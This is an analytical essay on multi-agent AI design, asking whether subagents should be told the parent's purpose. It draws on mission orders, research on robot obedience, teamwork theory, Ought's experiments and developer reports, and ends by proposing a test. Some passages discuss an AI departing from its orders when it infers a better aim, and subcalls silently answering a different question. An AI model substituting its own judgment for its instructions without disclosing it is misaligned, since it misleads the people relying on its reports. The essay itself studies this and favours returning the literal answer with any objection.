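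Teaching slides from UT Austin present these four items as a contract and give the example of a subagent that must find out why a PDF schedule is out of date. It must report the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix, without editing anything, and it must stop after 12 minutes. This is a good order in most respects, but it has no "in order to", so the subagent cannot tell what the parent needs most. The parent may mainly need a correct copy tonight because students are about to print the schedule, or it may need the cause because the same fault has happened three times this term.

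A message for the bus question on the pattern of a mission order would have four parts, one of them a purpose statement:

> Find the current list price of a 12-metre electric bus. The city will use your figure as the purchase cost in a ten-year comparison of diesel and electric buses. Use prices published in the past year, and leave running costs to another worker. Give one figure in pounds, before VAT, with its source. If you think the figure will not suit the comparison, give it anyway and add a sentence saying why.

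The purpose statement is nineteen words long. The limits serve the same function as the one-kilometre radius did for B Company, because they give the subcall facts about other workers that it could not infer. Most of the example questions in Stuhlmüller's 2018 talk for Ought were a sentence or two long, but he expected the right amount of detail to be at least slightly greater.

The last line of the message matters because a subcall may have no other chance to object. Anthropic's Claude Code doesn't give ordinary subagents the tool for asking the user a question. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, the lead model could not steer subagents while it waited for the whole batch to finish. A subcall in such a system can object only when it returns its answer, so the parent should leave room for an objection there.

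### What the subcall does with it

The subcall first does a small version of mission analysis, working out what answer would serve the purpose. For a ten-year comparison, that is whatever the city would have to pay to put an electric bus on the road. The subcall then compares this with what the task specifies, a list price. If the two agree, it answers the task as written.

If the question doesn't quite fit the parent's goal, the subcall can adapt its answer, for example by giving the list price and adding that it excludes delivery. If the list price would mislead the parent even with that note, the subcall should object, explain why, and suggest a better question.

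In each case the subcall should also give the literal answer, if there is one, because there may be a good reason for the question that was left out of the nineteen words. A subcall can return the price and the objection in the same message, whereas an officer has to choose between the bridge and the ford because his company cannot be at both.

### Purpose without a view of the ground

B Company's commander knows why he is holding the bridge, and he is also standing beside it. If he had only his written order and couldn't see the bridge, he might still find mistakes in the order, but he wouldn't learn that trucks could now use the ford. A subcall may have only its message. Knowing the parent's goal could help it find mistakes in that message, but not changes in the situation that the message doesn't mention.

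Some mismatches between a subtask and its purpose are visible from the message alone. A subcall told to find the first train to depart, with a purpose statement that mentions the earliest arrival, can see the mismatch without opening a timetable. But the parent had both facts when it wrote the message, so the subcall is only giving them a second reading. This can be useful, since a parent working quickly makes mistakes, but the parent could instead ask a separate subcall to check the proposed subtasks against the goal before sending them out. Stuhlmüller's scheme allows this, because a worker can use part of its budget to ask how to approach a problem before asking anything else. The workers would then not need to know the purpose, so mismatches of this kind are a rather weak argument for telling every worker what the parent wants.

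**Some mistakes are visible only with evidence the subcall can gather.** Suppose the city leases its buses and never pays a list price. Nobody could learn this from the message, but a subcall with access to the city's contracts could find it there. That subcall may be the only worker in the tree that opens them. A separate checker would miss the mistake, as would a parent that had not read the contracts. The subcall is in much the same position as the officer at the bridge.

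In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a subagent reads a full order history and returns a summary of 50 to 100 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Anthropic recommends a separate context most strongly where a subtask produces more than 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task, and where the parent has clear criteria for what to extract. The parent never sees what the subagent leaves out, which is the intended result if the criteria are right. If they are wrong, the evidence may be in text that only the subagent has read, and the subagent needs to know the purpose to recognise that evidence.

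Some problems can be noticed only by comparing the answers from different subcalls. Suppose one subcall returns the price of an electric bus before VAT, and another returns the price of a diesel bus with VAT included. Both were told about the ten-year comparison, and either answer would be fine if the other matched it. The duplicated searches on the semiconductor shortage were a failure of the same kind. Telling both subagents why the user was interested would not have told either of them what the other was doing, and Anthropic notes that its subagents could not coordinate. The parent has to prevent these mismatches by writing the same limit into both messages, or find them by comparing the replies. It helps to require each worker to state its assumptions in its answer.

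Which group a fault belongs to can depend on what the parent writes. If the purpose statement had mentioned "the city's leased fleet", a subcall could have flagged the problem with the question about list prices without reading any contracts.

### The price of a bus, three ways

The figures in this example are invented. The city needs 40 buses.

Given only the question, the subcall finds a manufacturer's price of £450,000 and returns it with a source. The answer is correct. The parent multiplies it by 40, gets £18 million, adds figures for electricity and maintenance from other subcalls, and compares the total with diesel.

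A subcall that also has the purpose statement returns the same £450,000, then adds:

> This price does not include chargers at the depot. A ten-year comparison will need them unless another worker is pricing them.

The subcall needed only the general knowledge that electric buses need somewhere to charge, not any documents. The "unless" is necessary because the subcall has no access to the rest of the tree. If no other subcall has the chargers, the parent has avoided an error that could change the result of a close comparison, since twenty chargers at £50,000 each would add £1 million, or about 6 per cent of the purchase cost. If another subcall does have them, the parent has lost a little time on a false alarm.

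In the third version, the subcall has the purpose and the city's transport contracts. It finds that the city leases its buses for £65,000 a year each, maintenance and batteries included. It replies:

> The list price is £450,000, but the city leases its buses and would not pay this. The lease would cost £650,000 per bus over ten years, including maintenance, so adding maintenance separately would count it twice.

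The warning at the end is useful even if the parent ignores the rest. The limits given to the subcall show that another worker is estimating running costs, so the subcall can detect that the two figures would overlap.

The subcall could not have found the lease without the documents. But if it had been given the contracts without a purpose statement, it would probably have searched them for a price, found one in an old tender, and stopped. It might have read the page about leasing on the way and had no reason to mention it.

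A capable model might well mention the chargers, or even the lease, without being told the purpose, because people who ask the price of an electric bus often want to run one. The purpose statement therefore helps only if it gets the subcall to mention something it would otherwise have left out.

### When a purpose statement pays for itself

The benefit and the costs fit into a short formula for the average gain from adding a purpose statement to one subtask:

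> gain = q(d1 − d0)L − (1 − q)(f1 − f0)c − k

The subscript 0 marks the rate without the purpose, and 1 marks the rate with it. L, c and k must share a unit, such as pounds or minutes. The values are again invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of subtasks that are ill-posed | 0.05 |
| d0, d1 | Share of ill-posed subtasks the subcall detects | 0.2, 0.6 |
| L | Loss avoided by detecting one | 100 |
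| f0, f1 | Share of sound subtasks it wrongly objects to | 0.01, 0.05 |
| c | Cost of a false objection | 10 |
| k | Cost of carrying the purpose | 0.5 |

Out of every 100 subtasks, five are ill-posed. Without the purpose, the subcalls detect one of the five. With it, they detect three. The two extra detections save 200, or 2 per subtask. Against this, the subcalls object wrongly to about four more of the 95 sound subtasks, which costs 0.38 per subtask, and carrying the purpose costs another 0.5:

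> 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 − 0.95 × 0.04 × 10 − 0.5 = 2 − 0.38 − 0.5 = 1.12

Setting the gain to zero and solving for q gives the break-even point:

> q = ((f1 − f0)c + k) / ((d1 − d0)L + (f1 − f0)c) = 0.9 / 40.4 ≈ 0.022

With these values, a purpose statement is worthwhile if more than about 2.2 per cent of subtasks are ill-posed.

The result depends heavily on how much the purpose improves detection. Suppose the subcalls have no documents and can find only the misfits visible from the message, so detection rises only from 0.2 to 0.25. The gain then becomes a loss of 0.63, and the break-even share of ill-posed subtasks rises to nearly 17 per cent. If every misfit lies between sibling branches, the purpose does not improve detection, and adding it produces a net loss however bad the decomposition is.

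A parent can also state the purpose to some subcalls and not others. In a tree of 1,000 subtasks, of which 5 per cent are ill-posed, stating the purpose to every subcall gains 1,120. Suppose 200 of the subcalls read documents and 23 per cent of their subtasks are ill-posed, while the other 800 do routine work such as arithmetic and only 0.5 per cent of theirs are. If the other values stay the same, stating the purpose to only the 200 gains about 1,680, because stating it to a routine subcall loses about 0.7 on average. The parent can't identify the ill-posed subtasks in advance, but it can usually identify the subcalls that will read something it has not read, and that may be a good enough guide.

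The carrying cost k is the hardest value to estimate. A nineteen-word sentence adds little to the token use of a multi-agent system, since Anthropic reported in 2025 that its own systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. But k also includes any bias that the purpose introduces into the answers, and the loss of answers that the tree can no longer reuse for a different parent. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model-generated reasoning* argues for fresh contexts partly because they make it harder for a model to use spurious information from the original question.

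The formula also leaves out cases where a subcall answers a different question without saying so. A false objection does little harm because the parent can read it and overrule it, but an unannounced substitution might do as much harm as an ill-posed subtask that nobody noticed. If knowing the purpose led subcalls to make a mistaken, unannounced substitution in 1 per cent of sound subtasks, with a loss of 100 each time, the gain would fall from 1.12 to 0.17. This is a strong reason for requiring the literal answer every time.

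### When inferring the aim beats obeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a similar choice mathematically. A person gives a robot one order after another. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but it does not know what that is, and it may carry out each order or do something else.

Every available action has features. If the action is choosing a bus, these might be its price, range and height. The person gives each feature a fixed weight, and the value of an action is the weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights and the robot does not. The person usually orders the best action but sometimes slips, with the chance of ordering an action *a* proportional to

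> exp(value of *a* / β)

When β is close to zero the person almost always gives the best order. When it is very large the orders are random.

An obedient robot carries out the latest order, while an inferring robot uses all the orders so far to estimate the weights, then takes the action that is best according to its estimate. Milli and colleagues define the robot's autonomy advantage as the expected value of what it does minus the expected value of what the person ordered. They prove that this advantage is never negative if the robot has a correct model of the person and makes the best use of the orders, because the robot can always carry out the order and departs from it only when it expects to do better. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake.

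The advantage involves a tradeoff, because a robot that always obeys can't do better than its orders. Over time, the inferring robot comes to follow only the orders that were best. It eventually gains more when the person is erratic, but takes longer to learn, since erratic orders are poor evidence of what the person wants.

A subcall has hardly any time to learn, because it starts fresh and sees one message. Milli and colleagues show that a robot that estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, a common method, carries out a first order as long as some set of weights would make that order the best one. Almost any sensible question passes this test, because somebody might want only the answer, such as the list price of a bus. A subcall given only a question therefore has little reason to do anything but answer it. A purpose statement gives it directly what the robot has to work out from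 a long series of orders.

The person and the robot in the model see the same situation, and the person's only mistakes are slips in choosing. The theorems therefore apply to misfits that are visible from the message, but not to the lease in the contracts, which the parent has not seen. Extra evidence would probably increase the advantage of inferring, but this is an extrapolation from the paper.

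A robot with a wrong idea of what a person cares about can do worse than one that simply obeys. Milli and colleagues simulated people who had ten features in mind and ten actions to choose from. When the robot's model lacked some of those features, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. When its model included extra, irrelevant features, it obeyed more than a robot with the true model and still did better than a blindly obedient one. They conclude that giving a robot too many features is much safer than giving it too few.

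Suppose the parent asks for the price of a single-decker bus because the route passes under a low railway bridge, but its purpose statement mentions only the lowest cost per seat. The subcall works out that a double-decker is cheaper per seat and prices that instead. This serves the stated purpose, but a double-decker doesn't fit under the bridge. The obvious remedy for a missing requirement is a fuller purpose statement, but that makes it harder to keep contexts small.

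Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its list of features is incomplete. For an initial period, it obeys every order. It also estimates the weights from each order alone and checks whether that estimate would have led it to carry the order out. If the list is complete, the estimate should nearly always have done so. If it often would not have, the list is probably incomplete and the robot should go on obeying. In simulations with an initial period of ten orders, a robot that made this check did better than one that did not when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

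A developer could similarly collect old subtasks that turned out to be sound, send each one to a subcall with its purpose statement, and count how often the subcall objects or proposes changing the question. This would estimate f1, the rate of false objections. A high rate would suggest that the purpose statements omit something important to the parents' goals.

Milli and colleagues want robots to err on the side of obedience for now. This has a drawback for their robot, which can take only one action at a time and so must give up either the order or its own better idea. A subcall can mostly avoid this choice by returning the literal answer with an objection attached, provided the parent reads both.

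### What partners owe each other

An inferring robot has no duty to tell anybody what it decides to do. A separate line of work on teams starts from the duty to tell teammates. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes two drivers, one leading the other until the second knows his own way home. Each intends to do his part and knows that the other does too, but this is not enough to keep them together. The leader may reasonably give up and speed away if he realises that he doesn't know where the other man lives, and the follower may stop to enjoy the view if he recognises his own street. Even if neither would do this, each may suspect the other of it. For example, if the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may assume that the follower now knows the way and drive on.

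Levesque and colleagues begin their solution with one person's commitment. Someone is committed to a goal *p*, for a reason *q*, if he believes *p* is not yet true, wants it to become true, and goes on wanting this until he believes one of three things:

- *p* has come true.
- *p* can never come true.
- *q* no longer holds.

Two partners stay committed until they both believe that *p* is achieved or impossible and each knows that the other believes it. If one of them discovers this first, that partner takes on a new goal of letting the other know. For example, the follower who recognises his street has to signal before he turns off.

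In the 1990 definition, a partner must tell the other when the goal has been achieved or is impossible, but not when the reason for it, *q*, has lapsed. The partners may drop the goal for that reason only once both agree that *q* has lapsed. Strictly, a partner who learned of the lapse alone would have to keep pursuing the goal until the other knew too. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) developed the theory further, and a summary on MIT OpenCourseWare lists irrelevance alongside success and impossibility as something partners must be able to communicate.

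B Company's commander had to report an impossible task after the shelling and an irrelevant one after the sergeant's report.

A subcall given a bare question can report that it has found the price, or that no manufacturer publishes one. It cannot report that the price is irrelevant, because it was not told what the price was for. In the theory's terms, it has *p* without *q*. The purpose statement supplies *q*, but only if the parent words it carefully. Suppose *q* is "the city wants to compare diesel and electric buses". That is still true after the subcall finds the leases, so the subcall has no reason to report that the price is irrelevant. It would have a reason if *q* were "the city will use your figure as the purchase cost", because the leases make that false. A useful purpose statement therefore has to include how the parent will use the answer, not just the name of the larger project.

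Even a well-written *q* does not cover the chargers. The list price exists, the subcall can find it, and the parent can still use it. The only problem is that the price excludes the chargers. A partner who did only what the theory requires could return £450,000 without mentioning this. To mention it, the subcall has to infer the parent's goal, as the robot does in the model by Milli and colleagues.

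Under the theory, the parent also has duties to its subcalls. If one subcall discovers the leases, the parent should tell any other subcall still collecting list prices to stop. Anthropic's research system could not do this in 2025. That limitation hardly matters for a subcall that takes two seconds, but it might for one that spends an hour reading contracts.

The leader of the convoy can keep driving without constantly checking, because the follower has agreed to signal, and no signal means that he is still following. A parent can similarly treat a subcall's silence as evidence that the subtask is well-posed, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the subcall was given the purpose. With the invented values used earlier, 5 per cent of all subtasks are ill-posed. Among those to which the subcall raises no objection, about 4 per cent are ill-posed if it was not given the purpose,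 and about 2 per cent if it was.

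## Experiments with workers and models that see only part of the task

The detection rates in the bus example are invented, but researchers have run several experiments in which people or models worked on a problem while seeing only part of it. Most tested something else, such as whether a group could solve the problem at all, but they give some idea of what workers miss when they can't see the whole task.

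### Ten minutes on someone else's program

In the autumn of 2018, Ought asked programmers to solve puzzles from the website Project Euler in relay. The puzzles need both some mathematics and a working program. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes the next player took over all three, and so on until somebody had the right answer.

Ninety-eight people signed up. They made 281 attempts on 40 problems over about 47 hours and solved four of them. (A later count gives 103 players and the same four solutions.) The organisers thought one of these players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone, so 47 hours might have been enough for about 30 problems even at 90 minutes each. That comparison favours solo work, because some players could not have solved the problems alone either, and most were new to the relay.

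Every player could read the original problem, so they all knew the purpose but were short of time. One player later recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no next step, and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes just to read what others had left. This player felt most useful when somebody had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which took ten minutes and did not require understanding the rest of the problem.

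This is one person's memory, but it fits what Ought found. It helped when players spent part of their turn preparing for the next one by restating the problem more simply, writing tests for the pieces and marking which tasks were ready to start. The prime test was a self-contained subtask, but someone who understood the larger problem had to choose it first.

The same player thought that finding a bug was different, because it often requires understanding both the problem and the program. In the longest relay, 41 people worked on one problem, and a mistake in a single line survived to the end. A purpose statement would have added nothing, since all 41 could already see the problem. They needed more than ten minutes to compare the problem with the code.

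Ought also tried real decomposition trees at about this time. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, usually with 90 seconds for each workspace. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Ought decided that limiting how many characters each worker could read and write would be better than limiting time, because the rush was making the problems harder than necessary. It hesitated to draw conclusions about decomposition itself, which seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

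### Judging one step of an argument

Ought's next published experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), came closer to bounded context. An expert read a film review, wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false, and built an argument for the claim in either case. In the fullest version, several subclaims supported the main claim, each backed by short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

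The judges had not read the review, and each judgment covered a single step. Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and had to say how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did.

The analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted.

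| What the argument contained | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| The claim and quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 0.91 | 0.42 |

In the fullest version, the judges accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but they also rejected more than half of the true claims. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance, so the steps helped the judges.

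These figures overstate how well the method works. Ought chose the passing marks after seeing the data, separately for each row of the table. For the bottom row, a step passed if its most sceptical judge, or nearly the most sceptical, gave it more than a 23 per cent chance. With another reasonable setting, precision fell to 0.60. So few claims were accepted that accepting one more false claim would have lowered precision from 0.91 to 0.83. Ought did not claim to have shown that subclaims helped.

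To find out why judges accepted false claims, Ought used a more lenient setting, and nine false claims passed. In eight of the nine, the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. Eight of the nine also had steps that were too complicated.

In one of Ought's examples, the judges needed the rest of the review, and telling them more about the purpose would not have helped. The false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists, and the quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats". A judge who saw only these quotations could reasonably conclude that the activists were teenagers. Elsewhere the review made clear that they were immature adults, one of whom had finished college.

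Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. One subclaim, that the reviewer was excited to see the film spreading, was true, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

The judges who compared the subclaims with the main claim could see both, so they knew what the subclaims were for, but they still missed the gap between them. Knowing the purpose might have been more useful to the judges one step below, who only had to decide whether the reviewer was excited. If they had known that the argument needed excitement about politics, they could have checked the quotations for it, though they might not have found the answer in about 200 characters of supporting text.

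The second expert had read the whole review and could have explained the mistake, but Ought's rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no quotation showed that the argument had skipped a step. Ought proposed allowing explanations in future rebuttals. A subcall whose parent accepts only a number similarly cannot explain a problem it finds, even if it was given the purpose and has read every document.

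### Sharing more context, and sharing less

Language models later took over the workers' role, and their developers have described failures more than they have measured them. A four-word instruction led one of Anthropic's subagents to research the wrong semiconductor shortage. Anthropic then taught the lead model to write fuller instructions, changing several parts of them at once, but gives no figure for how much this helped.

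The system still did well with isolated subagents: on Anthropic's internal research test in 2025, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 working alone. This does not show that isolation is harmless, because the gain may have come from using more tokens. Anthropic thinks this is the main reason such systems work, and in a separate browsing test, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance.

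Walden Yan's *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), published one day before Anthropic's account, argued that developers should avoid multi-agent systems by default. Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. His example is a request to build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One subagent is told to make a moving background with green pipes and makes one that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another is told to make a bird that moves up and down, but its bird moves nothing like the one in the game.

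A purpose statement would probably prevent this, because a subagent told that the pipes were for Flappy Bird would not draw Mario's. Yan considers this remedy but thinks it is too weak. In a real product, the request comes from a long conversation, and the parent may have searched through files before deciding how to divide the work, so many details could affect what a subtask means. He wants subagents to see the full record of what earlier agents did.

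Even then, Yan writes, two subagents working at the same time may give the bird and the background different visual styles, because neither can see the style the other chose. Two workers who know the same goal can still produce results that don't fit together, like the two bus prices with and without VAT. In 2025 Yan preferred a single agent that does everything in order.

Yan's argument is plausible, but the game is a thought experiment, and he admits that it may seem contrived. He also doesn't compare a subagent that has the full record with one that has a good sentence about the goal.

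By April 2026 Yan's view had changed somewhat. In *Multi-Agents* (2026), he reports that Cognition now uses several agents successfully if only one of them writes the code. Another reviews it, finding an average of two bugs in each change Devin proposes, about 58 per cent of them severe. Cognition found that review worked best when the reviewer shared no context with the coding agent.

Yan gives two reasons. The reviewer has less text to read, which helps because models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows. It also has to work out what the code does without a specification, so it can question something the first agent accepted because the user had asked for it, such as an insecure design.

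The second reason counts against purpose statements. A worker that knows what the parent wants may also accept the parent's assumptions and miss a fault that a worker without that knowledge would see. But Yan gives no figures for reviewers with and without shared context, and the two differ in both what they know and how much they have to read. Cognition still uses the purpose after the review. The first agent filters the reviewer's findings against the user's request, so that the two agents don't get stuck in a loop or do unwanted work.

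In another Cognition arrangement, a cheaper model can ask a stronger one for advice. If the question depends on a file the cheaper model has never opened, the stronger model should tell it to read the file and ask again. According to Yan, its default is often to make up theories instead. Yan recommends giving the stronger model a copy of the whole conversation, which would usually include the goal. If he is right about the default, having the goal is not enough to make a model object to a bad question. Cognition gets better results by asking the stronger model to offer guidance beyond what the cheaper one requested.

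Yan also reports that a Devin managing others tends to give overly detailed orders about code it has little context on, and to act as if the others had the same context it does, when they don't. A manager that makes this mistake would have no reason to write down the purpose, because it would treat the purpose as already known. Subagents also don't send messages to the rest of the team by default. Cognition was still working on all of these problems in April 2026.

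### What failure counts leave out

Pan and colleagues produced the best-known classification of failures in multi-agent systems, which *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises. They had expert annotators examine five open-source systems on 150 tasks, and identified fourteen types of failure. They also tried defining the agents' roles better and organising the agents differently, but these changes were not enough to fix the failures.

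*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives figures for the same classification: 11.8 per cent for ignoring the task specification, 7.4 per cent for drifting away from the task, and 6.8 per cent for failing to ask for clarification. A purpose statement might reduce any of these.

None of the three measures how many subtasks are ill-posed. An agent might be told to price a bus that the city will never buy. If it does so, it has obeyed its specification, stayed on its task and met nothing ambiguous. If it prices the lease instead, an annotator might well record that it ignored its instructions. Annotators who use the classification mostly treat the instructions as correct and check whether the agent followed them, so their results can't show what share of subtasks are ill-posed, and the value of a purpose statement depends on that share.

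Pan and colleagues concluded that better models would not remove all these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes them as saying that good design "requires organizational understanding", because capable people can also fail badly in a flawed organisation. The Prussian reformers would probably have agreed, but this does not establish whether a developer should include nineteen words on the purpose.

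A newer study, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), suggests that missing evidence matters more than unclear roles. It examined 3,211 failed debates, in which several models answered the same question, read each other's answers and tried again. It also compared systems that differed in only one respect. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting the models look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Giving each model an explicit role had no detectable effect.

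A role differs from a purpose, and these models were debating rather than doing subtasks. Still, the groups misunderstood the question even though every model had all of it. A misreading of the problem persisted in 60 per cent of failed debates, compared with 8 per cent of a sample of successful ones. As with Ought's judges, knowing the purpose of the work did not make up for missing text, and having the text helped a great deal.

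### A million steps without the history

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking result for narrow contexts. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves.

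Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the previous move and the current position of the disks, but not the rest of the million-move history, and returned the next move and the new position. For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. The system finished the puzzle without an error.

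The voting explains how this was possible. Let *p* be the chance that one answer is right, *k* the required lead and *s* the number of moves. If errors are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, then:

> chance of a perfect run = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^s

If a call is wrong once in a thousand times, a perfect run of a million moves is practically impossible without voting. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35 per cent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9 per cent. Short steps make voting practical because many calls can easily return the same single move but will hardly ever return the same sequence of a thousand.

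The prompt for every call included the purpose, so this result is not strong evidence that workers don't need to know it. The prompt gives the rules, then the goal of moving the whole stack to the third peg, then a procedure for choosing the next move. Meyerson and colleagues call this minimal context, which is accurate in that it leaves out the history, but it still includes the parent's goal.

The calls probably did not need the goal, because a worker can follow the procedure without knowing where the stack should end up. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the next move shifts that disk clockwise to the next peg. Otherwise, the next move is the only legal one that does not involve the smallest disk.

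Meyerson and colleagues point out that the procedure works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, it would take the stack to the middle peg. All of the about 2.1 million moves could follow the procedure correctly, and the stack would still end up on the wrong peg. Voting would not help, because all the voters would be following the same procedure. Meyerson and colleagues did not try this, but it would be a good example of a tree full of ill-posed subtasks. Each call would have the goal, the procedure and the number of disks, which is enough to discover the mistake.

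A call that did discover it would have trouble reporting it. The system discards answers of more than 750 tokens, so a long objection would be lost. If the objection were short and the answer correctly formatted, the program would read only the move and the new position.

Discarding long answers can save a system from considering false objections. At step 539,011, one answer wrongly described the instructions as ambiguous because it had counted disks buried under other disks as free to move. It ran to 2,048 tokens, while one of the shortest answers took 256. A system that had stopped to consider the objection would have wasted its time, and over a million steps even rare false objections would waste a lot of it.

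Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from coming up with it, and tested only the first, except in a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers. There, several models proposed ways to split the problem, and others voted on which to use before work on the parts began. This voting is a version of the separate checker described for the bus question, and can catch a bad subtask without telling the workers its purpose. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication suits this approach because the workers are unlikely to discover anything the parent did not know.

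### What developers tell parents to write

Two sets of instructions for parent models differ on whether the parent should explain a subtask's purpose. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) requires subtasks to be "concrete, well-defined, and self-contained", and tells the parent to narrow each request to the output it needs next. *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models delegate work, also requires self-contained instructions, but they must include "clear motivation and rationale", along with background, limits and standards for accepting the result, without being wordy.

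The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists what a subagent's instructions should include: the exact question, the permitted sources and tools, the format, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The list leaves out the reason for the question. A user who wants the subagent to know more can start it as a fork, which inherits the parent's entire conversation. In military terms, the subagent gets either a short order or everything the commander has heard, though a user can add a sentence of purpose to the order.

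Some designs deal with bad subtasks in other ways. *ScopeAct* (2026) describes an agent that operates mobile apps. A reasoning model divides the user's request into subgoals and hands them to a second model, which chooses what to tap. The second model can signal that it has been interrupted and hand back control. When all the subgoals are done, the reasoning model compares the state of the device with the original request. This check against the user's purpose comes after the agent has acted, which is reasonable for changing a setting but less so for sending a message to the wrong person.

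In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), subagents write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They cannot see the parent agent's conversation, but the parent may attach a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples. A subagent asked to prove one of these statements could see at once from the list that the task was impossible, even without knowing its purpose. Knowing only the purpose would not have been enough.

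*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in treating context as something to choose. A parent model writes an instruction for each subagent and selects its background, tools and model. Using Gemini 3 Flash, the system solved an average of 72 per cent of tasks at the first attempt across three tests of research, programming and computer use. The next best system with the same model averaged 49 per cent. Ruan and colleagues attribute part of their success to careful selection of context. But that context can be anything relevant to the subtask, including earlier results, and the competing systems differed in many other ways, so the higher score can't be attributed to stating a purpose.

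### A test of the purpose alone

None of these studies varies only whether a subagent knows the parent's goal. A brief search found no experiment that does, or that adds only the reason for an instruction, though one may well exist. Shattuck's experiment with company commanders didn't make this comparison either, since all of them received an intent statement. It would be much easier to make with models, because a researcher can give the same subtask to a fresh copy of the same model as often as necessary.

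The test could use three versions of each message, which differ by one sentence. For the question about the list price of a bus, they might be:

| Version | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Bare | None |
| Purpose | The city will use your figure as the purchase cost in a ten-year comparison of diesel and electric buses. |
| Filler | The library opened its first reading room in 1931 and now lends books to the school, hospital and docks. |

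Both sentences have nineteen words. The filler shows whether extra text, regardless of its content, changes the answers, perhaps by distracting the model or making its responses longer. The filler should not mention a city or buses, because either would hint at the purpose.

All three versions should end with the same invitation to object. Otherwise, a model that objected more often in the purpose version might have done so only because it took the invitation as permission. Given Yan's experience with advice between models, the researchers should also repeat the test without the invitation in any version, to see whether the purpose has an effect by itself.

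Some of the subtasks would be sound and others deliberately ill-posed. One way to produce both is to change the parent's purpose but keep the same question and documents. Asking for the list price is sound if the parent is checking a manufacturer's advertisement, but ill-posed if the parent is estimating what a city with leased buses will pay. Without the purpose, the message is identical in both cases, so a model could object more often to the ill-posed subtask only by chance. If it objects more often to that subtask when the message includes the purpose, the purpose must be the reason.

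Matched pairs like these would exaggerate the benefit, because real ill-posed subtasks sometimes look odd even to a worker who sees nothing else. A model whose prompt never mentioned creatine might still object to the question "What is cognition?" The researchers would therefore need a second set of subtasks, taken from the records of working systems. People who had read the root question would decide which ones were ill-posed.

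Both sets should contain faults that a model can find in the message, faults it can find only in the documents, and faults that appear only when someone compares the answers from several subcalls. A purpose statement should not help a model find the last kind, so if it seems to, the researchers should suspect their scoring.

For each reply, they would record four things:

- whether the literal answer was correct
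- whether the model objected
- whether the objection identified the real fault
- whether the model answered a different question without saying so

An objection for the wrong reason should not count as a detection, just as Shattuck and Woods did not want to count officers who stayed in the right place because they had misread the report. The scorer should not know which version the model received, although some replies will reveal it.

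A small test is enough if the effect is large. If including the purpose raised detection from 20 to 60 per cent, as in the invented figures for the bus example, about 20 ill-posed subtasks for each version would give an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. A rise from 20 to 25 per cent would require about 1,100. Detecting a rise in false objections from 1 to 5 per cent would require about 280 sound subtasks for each version. Even the largest of these tests would need only several thousand calls, whereas Meyerson and colleagues used more than three million to move their disks.

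The wording of the purpose statements could bias the result. A researcher who has planted a fault knows where it is and may write a statement that points to it. A safer method would be to have a model write the statements from the root question and the subtask, without seeing the list of faults. The statements would then also resemble those a parent writes in practice, including ones where the parent has misunderstood its own goal.

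## What stating the purpose does to bounded context

The people who proposed bounded context had several reasons for wanting workers to see so little. Stuhlmüller gave most of them in his 2018 talk for Ought. Paul Christiano, in *Universality and security amplification*, added an argument about security. Christiano sat on Ought's board, and the idea of amplification behind Ought's scheme is his. Others have since argued that narrow workers are easier to supervise. Together they hoped for these benefits:

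- Each step is small enough for a person or a model to do quickly.
- Everything that passes between workers is in writing.
- Once a worker has answered a question, the system can reuse the answer.
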